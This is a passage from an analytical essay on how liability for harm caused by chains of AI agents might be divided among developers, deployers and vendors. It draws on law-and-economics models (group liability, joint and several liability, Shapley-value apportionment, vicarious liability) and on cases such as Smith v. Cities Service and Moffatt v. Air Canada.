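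If nobody comes forward, however, the five people pay a total of $3,000 for a $500 injury. Levmore notes that the offender may expect society to refuse to impose this penalty. If the culprit thinks the court might instead divide the $500 among the five, confessing is cheaper only if he puts the chance of the $600 penalty above 80%. Few courts could make the threat that believable, especially if carrying it out would bankrupt people who had probably done nothing wrong.

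These payoffs also give innocent members a reason to confess. A member who expects everyone else to stay silent saves $100 by confessing to something he did not do. Miceli and Segerson point out that members want to hand over somebody, but not necessarily the right person. Unless the group has to supply evidence, the result may be no better than picking a member at random. In *The Case Against Collective Liability* (2021), Dillbary argues that group liability can lead people who know the truth to lie, or to agree on a lie with the others.

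Companies could do this more easily than nurses could. They might arrange for a tool vendor with no assets to take the blame, which would let the rest of the chain escape and leave the victim with nothing. A regulator should ask for logs that it can check against the other firms' logs, and give no credit for a confession alone.

If the threat does work, the group penalty becomes considerably more valuable. Miceli adds a probability q that the group hands over the true offender, which makes the penalty's value B − (1 − q)(n − 1)k. In the five-company example, a q of 50% would raise that value from $60,000 to $80,000. Miceli suggests that the threat suits groups of moderate size that do not last long, because members of a large group may not know who did it and members of a small, close group may protect one another. A chain of agents is usually small and short-lived, but the companies behind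 it may do business together for years. A system provider that depends on one developer's model may hesitate to accuse that developer.

### When firms can police one another

Miceli and Segerson's model leaves out the possibility that the other members might prevent the harm, which could be the best argument for group liability. Dillbary and Miceli describe the economist Hal Varian's version of this argument, which uses the loans that Grameen Bank made to villagers in groups. The bank could not tell which borrowers were reliable, but their neighbours could. The bank made each member guarantee the others' loans but let villagers form their own groups, a choice that most men in a frankpledge tithing did not have.

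*Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) analyses what such policing requires. In the model, group members first decide whether to do something costly that benefits the whole group. Each member then audits a neighbour, sees an imperfect signal of what the neighbour did, and punishes the neighbour if the signal is bad. In the next round, another member checks whether the auditor did the audit. Another round is always possible, so an auditor can never be sure that skipping the audit is safe.

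A group penalty could create the shared interest that this model requires. Suppose a regulator will fine each of five companies $100,000 if their chain causes a data leak, and one company can remove a 10% risk of a leak by running a $20,000 test. The test saves the five companies $50,000 in expected fines, but only $10,000 of that goes to the company that runs it. Acting alone, that company would skip the test, because running it would leave the company with an expected loss of $10,000.

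For the others to change its mind, several conditions have to hold:

- **They can see something useful.** Suppose an audit finds a problem 10% of the time if the company ran the test and 60% of the time if it did not. Skipping the test then raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points.
- **They can punish enough.** With that signal, the punishment has to be at least $20,000 to cancel out the $10,000 gain.
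- **Audits are cheap.** If skipping an audit also raises the chance of a $20,000 punishment by 50 points, companies will do the audit only if it costs less than $10,000.
- **The companies can't easily call it off.** Once the work is done, audits and punishments only cost them money, so they would all prefer to cancel. Levine and Modica find that the threat holds only if getting together to renegotiate is expensive enough.

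The benefit to the group must also exceed the total cost, including the cost of punishing careful companies because of a misleading signal. When these conditions hold and the benefit is large enough, even very large groups can keep every member contributing, whereas only small groups can do so without peer discipline. The result for large groups assumes that auditors stay equally close to the members they check as the group grows.

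That assumption could suit an agent chain, in which each company would check only the companies it exchanges work with. A company could test a partner's agent before connecting to it and stop sending it work after a bad result. However, A2A hides the remote agent's model, tools and plan, so these checks may reveal little. A small system provider also can't do much to punish a model developer by leaving if the developer has thousands of other customers. Peer monitoring looks more plausible when the larger company watches the smaller one, as when a system provider inspects its tool vendors.

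People do not always respond to group liability as the theory predicts. In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) found in laboratory experiments that it can encourage the conduct it is meant to deter.

### Innocent firms and missing logs

All of these schemes make innocent firms pay. The models count the harm to those firms, but the enforcer decides how much weight to give it. Dillbary and Miceli warn that real enforcers often ignore this harm or give it too little weight, particularly when it falls on people they do not regard as equals. A regulator could similarly undervalue the harm to small vendors, which have less money for lawyers than a large developer.

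Miceli replies that members who protect the offender are themselves guilty of something. If a firm refuses to produce logs that would show who leaked the data, making it pay is not the same as punishing a bystander, so k in the formula is lower for that firm, possibly close to zero.

The reply fails for a firm that hands over everything it has and still can't identify the culprit. The Ybarra defendants were in that position, if they were telling the truth. A fairer rule would let a firm escape the group penalty by producing complete records, even if the records didn't identify the culprit. The penalty would then fall only on firms that kept no logs or would not share them. Some would have good reasons for not sharing, such as protecting other customers' data, but a court could let an independent expert inspect their logs in private.

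Levmore's larger penalty is also easier to defend under such a rule. If two firms withhold their logs and split a $100,000 loss, the guilty one saves $50,000 by hiding. A penalty of $120,000 on each would remove that advantage. A court might impose this penalty because it would punish each firm for its own refusal to open its records. The regulator would have to specify in advance which logs a firm must keep. Otherwise, a guilty firm could hand over a nearly empty file and call it complete.

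With complete logs, investigators might also find that no single firm was at fault, for example because two agents were safe alone but dangerous together. Miceli and Segerson's model does not cover this case because it assumes a single offender. The legal scholars Cooter and Porat propose a rule that does not require one. Each participant in an activity would pay for all of the "excessive harm", which is the total harm the participants caused minus the harm that would have remained if everyone had behaved optimally. A court could apply this rule without tracing the harm to anyone, but it would have to estimate how much harm a well-run chain of agents would still have caused.

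## Economic models of dividing damages among several firms

In many accidents, a court knows which companies contributed and only has to decide how much each should pay. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) is an early economic analysis of this problem ("tortfeasor" is the legal word for someone who commits a civil wrong). Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, survey the later work and conclude that neither joint and several liability nor several liability is better in every case. The better rule for preventing accidents depends on how much money the defendants have, while the better rule for settlements and fairness depends on whether a victim who beats one defendant in court is also likely to beat the other.

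### Two firms and a $1,000,000 loss

In a hypothetical example, an agent's model developer and its deployer might together cause a customer to lose $1,000,000. Each firm can spend $30,000 on care, such as testing the model or restricting the agent's permissions. The chance of the loss is 10% if neither firm takes care, 6% if one does and 2% if both do.

Care by either firm therefore costs $30,000 and reduces the expected loss by $40,000. If both firms take care, the total expected cost, including the cost of care, falls from $100,000 to $80,000.

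If the law imposes strict liability and splits the damages equally, a firm that takes care saves only $20,000, because the other firm gets half the benefit. So neither takes care, and each expects to pay $50,000. Both would be better off if both took care, since each would bear only $40,000. Joint and several liability makes no difference while both firms can pay, because whichever firm compensates the customer recovers half from the other.

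Kornhauser and Revesz describe the same problem with two firms that dump waste at one landfill. Each pays in proportion to the waste it dumps, and the damage grows faster than the amount of waste. If the damage in dollars is the square of the total tons dumped and each firm dumps one ton, the damage is $4 and each pays $2. If one firm then dumps two tons, the damage rises to $9 and that firm pays $6. Its bill rises by $4 although it caused $5 of extra damage, and the other firm pays the remaining $1.

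### Why no split of the loss is enough

Changing the percentages does not help in the two-firm example, because each firm will spend $30,000 on care only if it bears at least three-quarters of the loss, and they can't both bear that much. An equal split would work if care cost only $15,000, but each firm's share shrinks as more firms join the chain.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, the members of a team choose how hard to work, and outsiders see only what the team produces. No rule that divides exactly that output among the members can make all of them choose the efficient level of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains that nobody can tell who slacked, so a fall in output has to reduce every member's share by enough to deter that member from slacking. With five members, the penalties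 must add up to about five times the lost output, but a rule that only divides the output can't take away more than the team lost.

This problem can be solved by letting the payments add up to something other than the output. In one of Border's examples, each member receives a bonus if the team hits its target and nothing if it misses, even though a team that narrowly misses has produced something. The equivalent in liability law is to charge the developer and the deployer $1,000,000 each, the full amount of the harm. Each then saves $40,000 by taking care, so both do. The state would have to keep the second million, because a customer who received $2,000,000 for a $1,000,000 loss might want the accident to happen.

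Kathleen Segerson proposed a charge of this kind in 1988 for pollution that regulators can't trace to its source, such as fertiliser running off many farms into one river. Each polluter pays according to the total pollution in the water, so it faces the full effect of its own discharge even though nobody measures that discharge. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a related liability rule that Miceli and Segerson proposed in 1991, under which each firm pays for the damage that its own conduct adds. This rule gives firms the right incentives when they choose how much care to take and whether to enter the business. But when damage grows faster than activity, as in the landfill, the firms together pay more than the victim lost.

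If both firms take care, each expects to pay $20,000 in charges, or $40,000 together, while the expected loss is $20,000. A regulator could return the $20,000 excess by paying each firm a fixed rebate of $10,000 in advance. The rebate would not weaken the firms' reason to take care, because they would receive it whatever they did.

Concealment is harder to deal with. Once a loss has happened, the two firms together owe $2,000,000 if the regulator finds out. They could offer the customer $1,500,000 to keep quiet, and all three would be better off. The charge therefore works best for harms that a regulator can detect without the victim's help, such as a polluted river or a public data leak.

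### When a court can judge each firm's care

Holmström's theorem assumes that nobody can see how much effort each member made. A court applying a negligence standard tries to find out, and if it succeeds, it does not need to charge anyone twice. *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) restates and proves Landes and Posner's main result, which is that both firms will meet the standard if the law requires the efficient level of care and careless firms must cover the whole loss. This holds however the law divides damages between two careless firms, and whether or not it allows contribution.

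In the two-firm example, if the deployer takes care and the developer doesn't, the developer alone is at fault and has a 6% chance of paying $1,000,000, an expected cost of $60,000. Taking care costs $30,000. If both firms are careless, they share an expected cost of $100,000. However a court divides it, at least one firm expects to pay $50,000 or more, so that firm prefers to take care. The other firm would then be the only careless one and would expect to pay $60,000, so it takes care too.

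Kornhauser and Revesz show that several liability can undo this result. In their model, if only one firm is careless, it pays only its own share, and the victim can't collect the careful firm's share from anyone. If the developer's share is 40%, being careless costs it $24,000, less than the $30,000 cost of care. The problem disappears if the court divides responsibility only among the careless firms, because the only careless firm then has a share of 100%.

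Courts also make mistakes about fault. Golding first considers a court that misjudges each firm's care in ways that neither the court nor the firms can predict. A firm may then take less care because the court might find the other firm careless too and make that firm pay part of the damages. But it may also take more care to improve its chance of escaping liability. If the errors are small enough, the court can usually set a standard of care that balances these effects, with or without contribution.

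The division of damages matters more when firms know things that the court does not, such as how much safety costs. If the court sets a low standard, firms that could cheaply do more will stop once they meet it, but if it sets a high one, firms with high costs may give up and risk being found negligent. Golding finds that courts can do better in this situation by reducing a careless firm's share according to the care it did take. For example, if one hunter fires twice and another fires once, and each shot adds separately to the risk of hitting a bystander, the first hunter should pay two-thirds of the damages.

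AI companies know much more than judges about what it costs to make an agent safer, so this is probably the more realistic case for agent chains. Choosing the formula is difficult, and Golding warns that a badly chosen one can produce worse results than a rule with no contribution.

### When the deployer cannot pay

Suppose the deployer owns only $100,000. It can't lose more than that, so under strict liability its own care saves it 4% of $100,000, or $4,000. That is too little to make it take care, no matter how the law splits the damages, but the developer's decision depends on the rule.

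Under strict several liability, the developer owes $500,000, and taking care would save it $20,000, which is less than the care costs, so it takes none. Under strict joint and several liability, it has to pay the $900,000 that the deployer can't, so taking care would save it $36,000 and be worth the cost.

| Rule | Deployer's assets | Developer saves through care | Deployer saves through care | Who takes care | Chance of loss | Customer collects |
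|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, split equally | Ample | $20,000 | $20,000 | Neither | 10% | $1,000,000 |
| Strict, each firm charged in full | Ample | $40,000 | $40,000 | Both | 2% | $1,000,000 |
| Negligence, joint and several | Ample | $60,000 | $60,000 | Both | 2% | $0 |
| Strict several | $100,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | Neither | 10% | $600,000 |
| Strict joint and several | $100,000 | $36,000 | $4,000 | Developer | 6% | $1,000,000 |
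| Negligence, joint and several | $100,000 | $90,000 | $6,000 | Developer | 6% | $100,000 |

The savings do not include the $30,000 cost of care. In the negligence rows, they apply if the other firm behaves as the table shows.

Strict joint and several liability also gives the developer a reason to vet the deployer. Even if the developer takes care, it faces a 6% chance of paying $900,000, an expected cost of $54,000. If the deployer took care too, that cost would fall to $18,000, so the deployer's care is worth $36,000 to the developer. Care costs the deployer $30,000 and saves it $4,000, so it would need only $26,000 to agree. The developer could offer a discount to deployers that pass an inspection, or refuse to supply those that fail. It could also look for a richer deployer that could reimburse it for half the loss.

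Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing, whatever the deployer does. The developer therefore has no reason to spend even $100 on checking the deployer, and after a loss, $900,000 of the customer's loss goes uncompensated. A court could change this by treating the choice of deployers as part of reasonable care, so that supplying an obviously unfit deployer would be negligent. The court would then have to decide how much checking is enough.

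### Why joint and several liability can backfire

The example suggests that strict joint and several liability is better than several liability whenever the deployer is poor. Kornhauser and Revesz find an exception, which they call a "domino" effect. One firm's insolvency can lead another firm to behave as if it were insolvent too, because having to pay the first firm's share as well as its own would bankrupt it whatever it did.

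In a variant of the example, a loss is certain and care affects its size. A firm with $500,000 has a partner with no money. If the firm spends $100,000 on care, the loss falls from $1,000,000 to $600,000.

- **Several liability, with equal shares.** The firm owes $500,000 if it is careless and $300,000 if it is careful. Care saves it $200,000, so it takes care.
- **Joint and several liability.** The firm owes $1,000,000 if it is careless and $600,000 if it is careful. Either amount bankrupts it, so it has no reason to pay for care.

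Neither joint and several liability nor several liability works better for every firm. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that joint and several liability works better for a firm with plenty of money, because the firm then takes account of all the damage it could prevent instead of only its own share. Several liability works better for a firm that can afford its own share but not the full damages. The two rules have the same effect on a firm that can't afford even its own share.

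However, the domino effect depends on whether care changes the size of a harm or its probability. Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, point out that the firms in Kornhauser and Revesz's model influence the size of a harm that is certain to occur. If care changes only the probability of a fixed loss, a firm's saving from taking care is the reduction in that probability multiplied by what the firm would have to pay, so a larger liability can't reduce the saving.

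The case for joint and several liability is stronger for measures that mainly make an accident less likely, such as testing whether an agent will break into a server, than for measures that limit the damage, such as capping the number of records an agent can delete. A medium-sized system provider might neglect the cap if its liability would bankrupt it with or without one.

Jacob and Lovat study a technology supplier and the industrial firm that buys from it, and argue that the best way to share liability depends on how much competition the supplier faces. The price a supplier can charge affects its incentive to improve its product. A rule that suits a developer with no serious rivals may therefore not suit a tool vendor with dozens. The laboratory experiment in *Several liability with sequential care* (2022) found that people do not necessarily follow the models' predictions about shared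 liability and insolvency.

### How the rules affect settlement

Liability rules also affect whether a case goes to trial. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, who could be the developer and the deployer. The customer has a 50% chance of winning against each, and a trial costs nothing. If one defendant settles, the claim against the other falls by the amount of the settlement.

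Under several liability, the customer expects $25 from each defendant at trial. All three parties are indifferent between a trial and a settlement for that amount, and any legal costs make them prefer to settle.

Joint and several liability changes the value of the claim if the customer's chances of winning against each defendant are independent. The customer now collects the full $100 by beating either defendant, which happens 75% of the time. The claim is worth $75, and each defendant expects to pay $37.50. If the developer settles for that amount, the deployer faces a claim for the remaining $62.50 with a 50% chance of losing, so it would pay no more than $31.25 to settle. The customer would end up with $68.75, less than the $75 expected from a trial against both. Joint and several liability therefore discourages settlement in this case, unless legal costs outweigh the difference.

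If the customer must either beat both defendants or lose to both, joint and several liability instead encourages settlement, at least when legal costs are low. A trial is then worth $50 to the customer, but settling with one defendant for $25 and the other for $37.50 brings in $62.50. The second defendant agrees to pay $37.50 because it would otherwise face the remaining $75 alone. If one defendant has very little money, the two rules have the same effect on settlement.

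A customer's claims against two firms in an agent chain could succeed or fail together, or they could have different outcomes. If the main dispute is whether the agent's action caused the customer's loss, one finding will probably decide both claims. If the dispute is about how carefully each firm tested or supervised the agent, the customer could easily win against one firm and lose against the other. Joint and several liability is therefore more likely to encourage settlement under strict liability than under negligence.

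A more valuable claim also gives firms more reason to take care beforehand, as Kornhauser (2013) notes in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*. Whether that is desirable depends on why the customer has only a 50% chance of winning. If the firms did cause the harm but the customer has trouble proving it, the higher value brings the firms' expected payments closer to the harm. If their responsibility is truly uncertain, they may pay too much.

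The extra burden falls unevenly. When one defendant is 25% at fault and the other 75%, and the customer has an independent 50% chance of winning against each, Kornhauser and Revesz's method gives expected payments of $31.25 and $43.75 on damages of $100. The first defendant has a third as much fault but pays about 70% as much, because the customer sometimes wins only against that defendant and collects the full damages from it.

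The victim can also still lose money when a defendant is insolvent. If one of the two equally responsible defendants in the earlier example has only $40, the customer's expected recovery at trial falls from $75 to $60, while the other defendant's expected payment rises only from $37.50 to $40. The customer bears most of the shortfall because it sometimes wins only against the defendant that can't pay in full. Joint and several liability protects a victim fully only if the victim can prove its case against a defendant with enough money.

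### Losses that grow along a chain

Sometimes one firm causes a loss and later firms make it worse. Suppose firm A's agent carelessly sends wrong payment figures, which costs a customer $400,000. Firm B's agent acts on them without a basic check and adds $300,000 to the loss. Firm C's agent repeats B's mistake in another system and adds another $300,000. B and C would have done no harm if A had sent the right figures.

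Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, divide such losses using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The formula considers every possible group of firms, works out how much each firm adds to the harm that the group would have caused, and averages the results. When harms occur in sequence, this amounts to splitting each stage's loss equally among the firms that had to act wrongly for it to happen. If the three stages cause losses of d₁, d₂ and d₃, the firms pay:

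- A: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
- B: d₂/2 + d₃/3
- C: d₃/3

A therefore pays $400,000 + $150,000 + $100,000 = $650,000. A court can also give the firms different weights if it considers one more blameworthy. The last row of the table treats C as three times as blameworthy as A or B.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays for the loss it directly added | $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
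| The first firm pays everything | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley value | $650,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Weighted Shapley value | $610,000 | $210,000 | $180,000 |

Ferey and Dehez call a division "unobjectionable" if every firm, and every group of firms, pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and no more than the damage its absence would have prevented. All four divisions in the table pass this test, so a court applying it still has a lot of freedom. The unweighted Shapley value follows if, in addition, what a firm pays does not depend on losses caused before it became involved, and a firm that adds no immediate loss pays the same as the next firm in the sequence.

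English judges reached a weighted version of this result in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was already weak from polio, tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled the whole claim for £165,953 and sought contribution from the hospital trust. The court attributed £53,945 of the damage to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It held the bank responsible for all of the first sum and 25% of the second, so the bank's final share was £81,947 and the trust's was £84,006.

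The Shapley value also splits damages when two agents are safe alone but dangerous together. Each company pays half, because neither agent would have caused the harm without the other. That may be fair, but in the two-firm example half the loss was too little to make either firm take care. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this conflict between fairness and incentives. With two firms in sequence, the best incentives may require the first to pay d₁ + d₂ and the second to pay d₂, which adds up to more than the loss.

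### Charging the first firm to fail

In a different kind of chain, one firm's failure makes every later firm fail too. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024), in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, study how much these firms invest in reliability before anyone knows who will fail. The intuitive rule, that the first firm to fail pays for everything, can be extremely wasteful. If the largest losses come at the end of a long chain, every earlier firm invests heavily to avoid liability, and together they can spend more than the loss they are trying to prevent.

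Every efficient rule in the model makes later firms bear part of the loss, on the grounds that they might have failed anyway. Suppose the stages cause the same losses as before, but B and C go wrong only because A does. If A had succeeded, B would have had a 90% chance of succeeding and C an 80% chance. The model's formula, with those chances as weights, gives:

| First firm to fail | A pays | B pays | C pays |
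|---|---|---|---|
| A | $886,000 | $54,000 | $60,000 |
| B | $0 | $540,000 | $60,000 |
| C | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |

If B fails first, for example, it pays its own $300,000 plus 80% of C's $300,000. C pays the other 20%, which reflects its own chance of failing. A court or industry body would have to estimate these chances. It might use an established agent's records, but a new agent would have none.

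Firms can also influence where a failure spreads. An agent that can't finish all its work may have to choose which other agents to let down. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm will choose badly if it pays only for the loss it directly causes. For example, it would let down a partner that loses $10 rather than one that loses $11, even if the first partner's failure makes 99 more firms lose $10 each and the second partner can absorb the problem. The total loss is then $1,000 instead of $11.

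Under one proposal, every firm in the network would agree in advance to pay a fixed percentage of any total loss, even a loss that doesn't involve it. Each firm's percentage could reflect how many of the possible routes for a failure run through it, and these percentages are also Shapley values. In simulations, most firms paid less on average, and their payments varied less, than when each firm covered only the loss it directly caused.

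A small percentage is enough in this model because choosing the less harmful route costs a firm nothing. Even a firm that pays 1% of the total wants the total to be as low as possible. But testing an agent costs money, and a firm that bears 1% of the loss gets only 1% of the benefit, so Holmström's problem applies again. Fixed percentages could therefore help agents decide which job to drop in an emergency, but companies would not pay for much testing because of them. They also need a fixed set of members, which a marketplace would have to provide for agents that find one another at run time.

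## One party answering for another: vicarious liability in theory and doctrine

Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, seems to suit AI agents, which work on someone's behalf and own nothing. A similar problem arose in Roman law with slaves, who did business and caused harm but were not legal persons.

### Pay, or hand over the wrongdoer

If a slave or son in a Roman household stole something or injured somebody, the head of the household could either pay the damages or surrender the wrongdoer to the victim. The jurist Gaius explains in the *Fourth Commentary* of his *Institutes* that it would be unjust for the household to lose more than the wrongdoer himself. If a slave worth 2,000 sesterces did 5,000 sesterces of damage, his master could therefore limit his loss to 2,000, so he had little reason to guard against damage above that amount. A master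 who had taken part in the wrong usually lost this option, as Miceli notes.

The claim followed the wrongdoer, so if the master sold the slave, the victim sued the buyer, and if the master freed him, the victim sued the former slave directly. *Book IV* of the emperor Justinian's *Institutes*, from the sixth century, describes the surrender of children as an inhumane practice that Romans had abandoned, but keeps the rule for slaves.

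For a slave's debts, by contrast, a master owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction or put the slave in charge of a ship or shop. Otherwise he generally owed only what had benefited him, plus the value of the *peculium*, a fund the slave managed. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) presents this as an early case of the law holding somebody responsible for an actor without legal personality.

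Surrender would be a poor remedy for harm by software, because a company could hand over one copy and go on using another. Companies can already limit their liability much as the *peculium* did. A firm that runs its agent through a subsidiary with $50,000 in the bank caps its loss at about that amount, unless the law lets victims recover from the parent company.

### When an employer answers for an employee

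Modern common law has no such cap. Employer and employee are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full damages from the employer. The employer can usually claim the money back from the employee, but *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) cites evidence that employers very rarely do.

The victim first has to show that the wrongdoer was an employee, which depends on whether the employer had the right to control how the work was done. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, a 1958 summary of American law, lists ten factors for deciding who is an employee, including who supplies the tools, how much skill the job takes, how long it lasts and whether the pay is by the hour or by the job.

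The employee must also have acted within the scope of employment. Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, describes this as a test of whether the wrong was a normal risk of the business rather than a personal one. It often matters whether the employee meant, at least partly, to serve the employer.

The rule does not normally cover independent contractors, but the company that hired one is still liable if:

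- it was careless itself, for example in choosing the contractor;
- the contractor appeared to be acting with its authority;
- the law does not allow it to delegate the duty in question; or
- the work was inherently dangerous.

The last exception covers only the risks that make the work dangerous. If a contractor digs beside a road and fails to fence the hole, the company that hired the contractor is liable to a passer-by who falls in. It is not liable if a workman building a fence around the hole drops a hammer on somebody.

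### Why the employer should pay

Sykes argues that it matters whether the law holds the employer or the employee liable, because employees usually can't pay for all the harm they do and contracts usually cost something to write. Without these two problems, the choice would hardly matter, since the employer and employee would agree on who should carry the risk and adjust wages to match.

If an employee with $10,000 has a 10% chance of doing $1,000,000 of damage, and the employer is not liable, the expected harm is $100,000 but the employee's expected loss is only $1,000. That is too little to make the employee careful, and the employer, which pays for the risk only through wages, hardly notices it. Insurance that protected the employee's savings would also have to cover the victim's losses, at an expected cost of $100,000, which probably exceeds the employee's wages. Sykes points out that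 an employer may even do better by seeking out insolvent people for dangerous work. An AI agent is the extreme case because it has no assets.

If the employer is liable, it bears the whole $100,000. It can then choose better staff, train them, check their work, limit what they may do, or give up the activity if the profits don't cover the harm. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, adds that a victim may be unable to tell which of a firm's employees caused an accident. The firm is more likely to find out, and even if it fails, it can retrain everyone.

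Parties other than employers can also stop somebody else's misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should penalise people such as accountants and lawyers for failing to prevent their clients' frauds. Gatekeepers prevent misconduct mainly by refusing to do business with the client, so the strategy works badly if the client can find a less scrupulous gatekeeper. A model developer may likewise be able to cut off a reckless customer, but this won't prevent much harm if the customer can quickly switch to another developer's model.

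### The petrol station with eleven operators

The contractor exception gives companies an obvious way to avoid vicarious liability. In *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.* (1965), a petrol station operator poured petrol into a hot carburettor. The can caught fire and he threw it onto the plaintiff, who suffered severe burns. The operator had little or no insurance and went bankrupt eight months later. The oil company owned the land, the building and the main equipment, but a federal appeals court found it not liable because the operator set his own hours, hired the attendants and ran the business from day to day.

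Sykes looks at the contracts behind the case. The operator was the station's eleventh in under seven years. Cities Service at one point cut his rent to a dollar a month and later guaranteed him net earnings of $335 a month, so it was keeping the station open as an outlet for its petrol. A salary might have made him an employee. As long as he was a contractor, customers carried much of the risk of a business that probably couldn't have covered its full costs. The company had no financial reason to send inspectors or refuse to lease to anyone without insurance, though it could have done either.

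Sykes criticizes the control test because it can reward a company for promising not to control its contractor. The better question is whether the company could have supervised the work cheaply. The same criticism applies to agent chains, where a system provider could write a contract that gives it no say over a tool vendor's security and then cite that contract when a customer's data leaks.

However, extending liability to everyone who supplies a business would go too far. Sykes gives the example of a customer who slips while shopping at a rural grocery that also sells petrol. If the oil company were liable, the bakery that supplies the store should be too, and every supplier would have to investigate the grocer's floors and finances. The maker of a database connector that thousands of agents use is much more like the bakery than Cities Service.

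### Paying for care that nobody can see

Vicarious liability works best when the employer can cheaply observe how careful the employee is, because it can then order employees to take care and dismiss anyone who disobeys. If the employer can see only whether an accident happened, it has to reward or punish luck as well as care.

In the previous section's two-firm example, $30,000 of care by either firm cuts the expected loss by $40,000. If the law makes a solvent deployer bear the whole $1,000,000 loss, the deployer takes care itself. It would also pay for the developer's care if it could verify that the developer had done the work.

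If the deployer can't verify that the developer ran the tests, the developer can take the money and skip them. The deployer would then have to pay for results. Since the developer's care lowers the chance of a loss by only four percentage points, the bonus for avoiding a loss would need to be at least $30,000 ÷ 0.04 = $750,000. A promise by the developer to pay $750,000 after a loss would work as well, if the developer had the money. But either deal leaves the deployer with only $250,000 at stake. Its own care then saves it just $10,000, less than that care costs, so it stops taking care. Reliable evidence of testing, such as an outside audit, makes it possible to get both firms to take care for a total of $60,000.

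Vicarious liability carries a further risk when the wrongdoer is poor. It makes such an employee less valuable to the employer, which may cut their pay, and someone who earns less has less to lose by being careless. Sykes thinks this rarely outweighs the benefits, because the employer also scales back an activity whose full costs it now has to bear.

Vicarious liability may also give employers a reason not to monitor their employees. Kraakman describes work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showing that monitoring lowers a firm's expected liability by preventing some misconduct, but raises it by producing evidence of the rest. The economists Chu and Qian find a similar problem when the employer is liable only if the employee was negligent, since the employer often holds the proof. A company running AI agents could respond by logging little of what they do. One remedy is to keep the employer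 strictly liable but add a heavier penalty if it failed to monitor. Another is to stop victims or prosecutors from using a firm's own safety audits against it, though in an agent chain those audits may be the only evidence.

### Who employs an AI agent?

Gabison and Xian treat the person or company that delegates a task as the principal, the legal term for someone on whose behalf another acts. The principal can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing an unsuitable agent (negligent selection) or in failing to watch it properly (negligent supervision). An agent that orders building materials for a library needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. Once an agent starts choosing other agents, Gabison and Xian expect claims to rest more on supervision than on selection.

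The comparison with an employee is imperfect because a deployer can't train the underlying model, and threatening to dismiss software may have no effect. *Beyond master-servant* (2005) argues that organisations should be liable because they ultimately determine whether the people working for them take precautions. The model developer has that kind of control over many of an AI agent's habits. Gabison and Xian note the argument that AI failures should be treated as product defects because users may be unable to find or fix them. Developers can respond that they can't foresee every use. In Alice's case, the developer had the best chance of training the model not to break into servers, while Y decided whether the assistant could act without her approval.

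Courts have so far dealt with simpler cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Because it treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, it did not need to compare the software to an employee.

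*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor is itself liable when it acts for its customers. Derek Mobley was rejected for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's hiring platform, and alleges that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. American anti-discrimination statutes cover agents as well as employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent because its customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated.

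The two cases have similar implications for incentives, since a company can't avoid liability by blaming its chatbot and a vendor may not be able to avoid it by blaming its customers. But in each case, the customer had knowingly chosen the vendor or the software.

### Agents that hire other companies' agents

Some scholars compare a group of agents to a firm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that produces a financial report by having one agent find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Like a corporation, the group can do something that none of its members can do alone.

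A corporation can be liable when several employees' actions add up to a wrong, even if no single employee was to blame. Kraakman explains this as liability for management's failure to supervise. A court could apply the same reasoning to the four agents in the example if one company runs them all.

Vicarious liability is harder to apply if four companies run the agents, because the companies share no management or bank account. Tomašev and colleagues expect that some groups of agents may also have no central coordinator. Gabison and Xian warn that if there is a coordinator, making it the only liable party gives nobody a reason to improve the agents below it.

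Treating the second company's agent as an employee of the first does not work well either. The table applies the *Restatement*'s factors, and Sykes's economic reading of them, to an agent that Alice's assistant finds through an Agent Card.

| Factor | Why it matters | The second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the details of the work | Shows whether the hirer can observe care | Y sees a card, a task number and status reports |
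| Separate business, special skill, own tools | A hirer outside the trade knows little about its risks | Another company supplies the model and tools |
| Length of the job | Repeat business lets the hirer reward care | Perhaps a few minutes |
| Whether the hirer is in business | A business can spread losses and learn from them | Y is |

Only the last row favours making Y liable, so a court would probably call the second agent's operator an independent contractor. Mukherjee and Chang reach a similar conclusion about copyright law. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. They argue that the user is not vicariously liable because they have no real ability to supervise the copying.

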